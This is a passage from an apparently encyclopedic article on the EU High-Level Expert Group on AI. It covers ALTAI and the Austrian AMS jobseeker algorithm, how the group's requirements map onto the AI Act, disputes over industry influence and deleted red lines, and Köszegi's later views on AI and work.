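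ALTAI's questions on fairness include whether the organisation has procedures against unfair bias, which definition of fairness it uses, whether it considered other definitions, and whether it consulted the people affected. Suppose that women with small children find work less often, partly because employers discriminate against them. A system that predicts this correctly is fair if fairness means equal accuracy for men and women, but unfair if it means that two equally qualified people should have the same access to training. ALTAI can make this choice explicit, but the AMS would still have to decide which definition to use.

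Under **accountability**, the group asks whether independent third parties can audit the system and whether people it harms have a means of redress. A jobseeker in the bottom group would need to know their classification, the main reasons for it and who can change it. An auditor would need the complete model and the outcomes for each group, including whether people who received less support stayed unemployed for longer, in which case the system may have contributed to the unemployment it predicted.

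In 2023, Köszegi objected that the AMS had moved a value judgement to a seemingly objective system. A predicted 20% chance of finding work does not determine whether someone should get more or less help. The AMS could just as well have spent the most on people with the worst prospects. Somebody at the AMS or in politics had to decide against that, but an adviser who sees only a person's group on a screen can easily think the decision follows from the data.

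ALTAI covers this objection only in part. Its questions about fairness come closest, but they concern how the system treats people, while the judgement Köszegi had in mind concerned the purpose of the classification. The AMS could have answered every question carefully and kept the same policy. In August 2020, a month after the group presented ALTAI, the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system, and the dispute went to court.

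### Reviews and use of ALTAI

Published evaluations of ALTAI are mostly reviews and single case studies, so they are better evidence of how usable the list is than of whether it prevents harm. In a case study published in 2021, Markus Borg and colleagues applied the list to a driver-assistance system still in development and found most of it applicable. They could disregard some questions about human agency and transparency, and they thought a supplier alone could not answer the larger questions about society and the environment. They asked for versions for different industries and stages of development, and for less repetition.

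Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reviewed the tool as a whole without testing it on a system. They considered its strengths and limits and how likely companies were to adopt it, and saw a gap between high-level principles and the practical support developers need. They also suggested borrowing from corporate reporting on environmental and social matters. The comparison is useful because companies began to take such reports seriously when investors and regulators started asking for them, and no one is required to ask for a completed ALTAI.

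More recent evidence suggests that systematic assessment of any kind is still uncommon. For *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed experts and providers and users of high-risk AI. It concluded that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in sensitive areas do not know how to assess it systematically. The agency did not evaluate ALTAI, but its finding suggests that use of the list had not become routine five years after its publication.

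### From the seven requirements to the AI Act

The European Commission says that the group's recommendations informed its White Paper on AI of February 2020, and that the seven requirements guided the legislation that followed. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (Smuha et al., 2021) describes the proposal as an attempt to express "lawful AI", the component that the Ethics Guidelines had named but not addressed. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

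The Act names the group in its recitals, the explanatory part before the binding articles. According to recital 7 (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 7*), the rules for high-risk systems should take the Ethics Guidelines into account. Recital 27 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 27*) lists all seven requirements, but as "non-binding ethical principles" that should inform voluntary codes of conduct and, where possible, the design of AI models.

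Much of their content nevertheless became binding for high-risk AI. This category covers AI in certain regulated products and in sensitive uses such as recruitment and access to public benefits. It would probably include a system like the AMS's. The table matches the requirements by subject with Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which Springlex (2024) hosts in an unofficial version.

| Requirement in the Ethics Guidelines | Duty for high-risk systems in the AI Act |
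|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee the system and to override or stop it (Article 14) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality and management of data (Article 10) |
| Transparency | Automatic logs (Article 12); instructions for the organisation that uses the system (Article 13) |
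| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Examination of the data for bias (Article 10) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None in these articles |
| Accountability | Technical documentation (Article 11); logs (Article 12) |

The Act matches the guidelines most closely on the technical requirements, where an engineer can show compliance with documents and tests. It has no counterpart to the requirement of societal and environmental well-being, which it mostly leaves to voluntary codes. Transparency became narrower, since the instructions under Article 13 go to the employer or authority that uses the system. People assessed with the system have to rely on other provisions, including a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions.

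The Act also requires only the weakest form of the worker participation that the group recommended. The group had asked for consultation and co-creation, but employers have to inform workers and their representatives, not consult them, before introducing a high-risk system at work. The union federation industriAll Europe complained that lawmakers had relegated consultation to a recital.

The prohibitions in Article 5 of the Act follow the group's order of severity fairly closely. The Act bans social scoring where it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. Its rules on surveillance are more selective. It forbids the untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, the use of AI to infer emotions at work or in schools. It restricts live face recognition by police in public places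 but allows it for some purposes, such as the search for missing persons. The Act does not cover military AI, so the group's recommendation on weapons had no effect there. The group deserves only part of the credit for these provisions, because the Parliament and the member states negotiated over the prohibitions for years after its mandate had ended.

FRA warns that companies and authorities could interpret the definition of high-risk AI in ways that create loopholes. Providers have a strong reason to keep their systems out of the high-risk category, because they then avoid all seven articles.

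The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The original prohibitions in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of the high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Whether an employer already had to comply with Articles 9 to 15 in December 2026 therefore depends on whether the Parliament and the Council adopted the later dates in time. If they did, those duties were still a year away.

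## Industry influence and Köszegi's later accounts of the group

The AI Act bans some uses of AI. The expert group had planned to name such uses in its Ethics Guidelines but did not. Two members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, blamed industry for this.

### How many members came from industry

In *No red lines*, first published by the German news site Netzpolitik in April 2019, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including lobby associations, the total rises to 26, half of the group's 52 members. In slides from March 2019 hosted by the European Parliament, Metzinger also counted 23 companies, along with 19 members from academia and 10 from civil society. He has no category for lobby associations, so he presumably put them under civil society.

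EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also reports 26 business representatives, but in a group of 56. The other members were 21 academics, six civil society organisations and three public agencies. The article does not explain the larger total, which may include replacements who joined during the group's two years.

Business therefore had between 44% and 50% of the seats, more than academia or civil society in both full counts. If all 26 business members in the higher count had voted together, they could have blocked a majority but not formed one.

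Pachl thought that counting seats alone understated the problem. She pointed out that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, through its own AI expert, the lobby association DIGITALEUROPE, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Yet the group had no academic expert on data protection and only four ethicists.

A Commission spokesperson defended the selection to EUobserver, saying that the members had varied expertise and that the group did not work only on ethics. This defence is reasonable for the investment recommendations, where it helps to know what companies need, but weaker for the Ethics Guidelines. EUobserver also reports that, according to internal documents, the Commission had at first planned for more experts from civil society and fewer from companies.

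Thiébault Weber, who led the drafting on skills with Köszegi, represented the European Trade Union Confederation. The confederation got a seat only after one of its member unions gave up its own. Weber called the selection undemocratic and complained that nobody knew the criteria. The Commission had published criteria in its call for applications, but applicants could not learn from them why it chose one qualified person over another.

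Funding makes the membership categories even less distinct. EUobserver found that at least nine academics and civil society representatives belonged to institutions with financial ties to large technology companies. Its list includes TU Wien, Köszegi's university. The digital rights group Access Now also takes money from such companies. A company's grant to a large university is very weak evidence about any one of its professors, and the article mentions no payment to Köszegi. Members appointed in a personal capacity had to declare that they were independent, but the Commission refused to release these declarations because they contained personal data.

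### How the red lines disappeared

Metzinger was responsible for drawing up the red lines with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. Bergmann's role in writing them is a reason not to treat the industry members as a single bloc. The two held several workshops and, as Klöver and Fanta report, arrived at a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

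Some of these bans would have been very broad. Taken literally, the ban on face recognition would have ruled out using it to search for missing persons, which the AI Act later allowed. A member could therefore have opposed part of the list without a commercial reason.

By Metzinger's account, however, the objection was to the very idea of a red line. After several meetings, Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger told EUobserver that industry representatives had threatened to leave the group if the word stayed in. Neither "non-negotiable" nor "red lines" appears in the final text.

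Pachl gave a similar account. She said industry members were keen to play down the risks of AI, above all Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. She also said Bonefeld-Dahl helped to get the term removed. Metzinger and Pachl represented different organisations, so their agreement makes it fairly credible that industry pressed for the deletion. But both had lost the argument, and there is no comparable account from the other side. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta, and neither she nor Google's representative answered EUobserver.

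The closest thing to a reply is a statement Bonefeld-Dahl issued when the guidelines came out. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the text the work of a "very diverse" group whose members came from all types of backgrounds and had worked hard to find consensus. That may well be true, but it does not answer the charge, because a diverse group that seeks consensus is especially vulnerable to pressure from members who threaten to walk out. Bonefeld-Dahl, who was co-rapporteur for the assessment list, also wanted companies and public bodies to try the list in practice before the group finalised it. Testing first makes good sense for a checklist, but less sense for a ban, which is meant to stop a harmful use before anyone tries it.

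Metzinger himself supplied a better argument for the companies. In *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview with the German university magazine Forschung & Lehre, he conceded that high ethical standards could drive researchers and investors to countries with low ones, though he still thought Europe was right to insist on standards. This argument is stronger against costly rules for ordinary products than against red lines, because Europe loses little that it wanted to keep if a company leaves over a ban on building systems for scoring citizens.

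Metzinger complained that, after the deletion, the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. He was right about particular uses of AI, but the text still treats human dignity as absolute. A developer planning a system to score citizens would have found questions to consider and trade-offs to document, but no sentence ruling the system out. The group included such a sentence in its Recommendations eleven weeks later.

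### What academics and the Commission cut

Industry was not responsible for every deletion. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, warning that AI systems might one day become intelligent enough to act independently, or develop consciousness or their own morality. In 2019, Metzinger considered this very unlikely but thought it wrong to ignore. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who was not a member of the group, had worked with him on some passages for the guidelines. None of these passages reached the final version, and Häggström (2019) wrote that he shared Metzinger's disappointment.

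Klöver and Fanta report that two academics in the group, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw unless the group removed the section. Only a footnote remained, which records that some members saw such risks while "many others consider this unrealistic". By these accounts, academics as well as companies got what they wanted by threatening to withdraw.

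Floridi's ties to industry complicate this. EUobserver reports that Google and Microsoft funded his laboratory at Oxford, and that he declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper he published while in the group. In 2019 he also joined a Google advisory council, which the company cancelled about a week after announcing it. Floridi replied that he did all his research and advisory work with full academic freedom and without influence from funders.

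Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who has compared lobbying by technology and tobacco companies, told EUobserver that funding can influence academia and policymaking without changing anyone's mind. Academics who are critical of these companies are less likely to apply for the posts they fund, he said, so views friendly to the companies become more common than they would otherwise be. If Abdalla is right, Floridi could be entirely sincere and industry could still benefit from having people like him in the group.

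However, there is no evidence that Floridi's funders wanted the section removed. Klöver and Fanta mention no industry ties for Dignum, who made the same threat. Many academics in 2019 saw talk of superintelligence as a distraction from harms that AI was already causing. The most likely explanation is that Dignum and Floridi simply disagreed with Metzinger.

The dispute over autonomous weapons also had more than one cause. Metzinger said in 2021 that many members wanted restrictions, while others preferred to leave the matter to national governments. The second view has a legal basis, because defence remains largely a national responsibility in the EU. Metzinger attributed the absence of weapons from the Commission's draft law to the arms lobby, but presented this as his opinion and gave no evidence.

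In 2020 Metzinger had mainly criticized the Commission. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, Köszegi's colleague on the Austrian council, complained that the Commission had published its White Paper on AI without direct input from the group and without waiting for its final results. Members had to read about the paper in the press. The two philosophers concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

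They also said that the group had recommended 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university, and that the Commission had ignored the idea. By 2021 Metzinger was saying that business representatives above all had stopped serious ethical work before it could develop. His example was the professorships, but by his earlier account the group had accepted that proposal and the Commission had dropped it. He also had an institutional interest in the proposal, which he openly acknowledged, because he represented the European University Association in the group. The proposal may have been a good one, but the companies were not the only ones asking for things that suited them.

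### The charge of ethics washing

In his slides, Metzinger defines ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The longer a debate lasts, the longer a company can keep its business model unchanged. He also accused governments of ethics washing. The criticism continued after the group ended. In *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign organisation that monitors lobbying in Brussels, again described the group as a channel for the influence of large technology companies.

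The charge is partly right about delay. In November 2018 the group broke off its discussion of new laws because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time. Klöver and Fanta observe that this gave DIGITALEUROPE, which saw little need for stricter laws, more time before binding rules arrived. But the Commission's tight schedule is enough to explain the interruption, which lasted only months. When the work resumed, Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for the draft on regulation. Pachl later called the result "rather watered-down".

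The guidelines clearly failed as a substitute for law, because the Commission proposed binding rules two years after their publication. The companies may still have hoped to avoid or delay such rules, even if they gained little time.

Metzinger also called the guidelines "deliberately vague" in the op-ed excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. EUobserver reports that the Commission left environmental and social well-being out of its draft law because it found these principles "too vague for a legal act". It is unclear whether anyone intended the vagueness, since 52 people trying to agree on wording will often produce vague text without meaning to. Despite his criticism, Metzinger called the compromise the best document in the world on its subject.

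### Köszegi's accounts after 2019

In her January 2019 keynote, Köszegi mentioned conflicts of interest in the group without saying whose they were. She spoke about the group's work again on 28 June 2021, at an online event with her colleague Michael Filzmoser. TU Wien's summary of the event, *AI is neither intelligent nor artificial*, describes the Ethics Guidelines as founded on human rights and lists the four principles. It does not mention industry or any dispute. The summary is weak evidence of what Köszegi thought about the group, because it does not separate her views from Filzmoser's and the event also advertised the university's management courses.

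Much of the talk was about trust. According to the summary, AI systems create an illusion of objectivity that leads people to trust them too much. They also turn employees from decision-makers into mediators between the client and the system. The talk complements the guidelines, which are mainly about how to make AI deserve trust, because even a well-made system can do damage if its users trust it too much.

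At one of its first meetings, the group argued about whether to write its texts in Google Docs, and chose a different system. Members argued again when Google's representative, Jakob Uszkoreit, proposed copying part of the company's own ethics guidelines into the group's text. Weber recalled that members refused. Köszegi told EUobserver that the proposal had made people angry because, although there was nothing wrong with the guidelines as such, "what Google does in practice is not okay".

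This criticism of one company's conduct does not show that Köszegi agreed with Metzinger or Pachl. The group rejected Google's proposal, so industry did not get its way in this case. The article, the summary of the 2021 talk, her 2023 lecture slides and a 2025 interview do not record whether she thought that companies had too many seats or had forced out the red lines. However, her remark raises a problem for the group's own work. If good wording is not enough when Google writes it, a company's promise to follow the Ethics Guidelines is not enough either, and somebody has to check what the company does.

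On 3 May 2023 Köszegi gave a lecture to the GPA, an Austrian trade union for private-sector employees. In her slides, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, she reused almost all of the group's framework, from the four principles to self-assessment and certification, and offered it as an answer to the question of what fair work needs.

Köszegi changes the group's framework by adding the words "out of the loop" to human-in-command, the broadest of its three modes of oversight. She places the three modes on a scale of how far people can intervene, and associates them with intervention, monitoring and expectation, in that order. The addition is realistic from an employee's point of view, because a manager may have full command over whether the company uses a system while nobody takes part in its individual decisions.

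Köszegi also asked the union whether people can bear responsibility for a process they do not control. The group had called for human oversight, but she doubted that employees could provide it when the system is opaque and they have lost the skills to judge its results. She cited early findings that people tend to prefer a system's suggestions and to ignore contradictory information, even when that information is correct.

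On a slide about the Commission's draft AI Act, Köszegi labelled the prohibited uses "Rote Linien" (red lines) and gave social scoring and subliminal techniques as examples. Metzinger had been told to remove the same term four years earlier. Her use of it need not be a comment on that dispute, since the group itself had used the term again in its Recommendations, and by 2023 it was an ordinary way to describe a ban. The slide shows that Köszegi was willing to present outright bans to a union audience as part of sensible regulation.

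That summer *Arbeit&Wirtschaft*, the magazine of the Austrian Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation, devoted an issue to AI, *Echt, jetzt?* (2023). It included a long interview with Köszegi, whom the magazine introduced as the chair of Austria's robotics council. In her editorial, Irene Steindl wrote that all the experts in the issue agreed on the need to help shape the technology now rather than later.

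By July 2025 Köszegi sounded less hopeful about what AI would do for employees. In *Aber die positive Botschaft ist*, an interview for the Austrian employment service, she said that AI needed regulation because of its many critical aspects. She did not mention the expert group, but she addressed one of its hopes, that AI would help to create meaningful work. She doubted that automating routine tasks would leave people more time for creative ones, and expected them to do more work in less time.

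Köszegi gave the example of a nurse who spends four hours of a ten-hour shift on documentation, which might take one hour with AI. Ideally the nurse would spend the three hours saved with patients, but because nurses are scarce, she thought it more likely that each would have to look after more patients. The nurse would also lose quiet time to recover from the emotional demands of the job. A hospital could meet all seven requirements and still use the system this way, since the outcome depends mostly on staffing and pay.

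Köszegi did think AI could help people who face language barriers get jobs they could not have got before, provided the technology was easy to access. But she was unsure whether AI would create as many jobs as it removed. She also asked how society could move the gains from automation to sectors such as care and education, which need staff but cannot achieve such gains themselves. She said this would have to start with decent wages.
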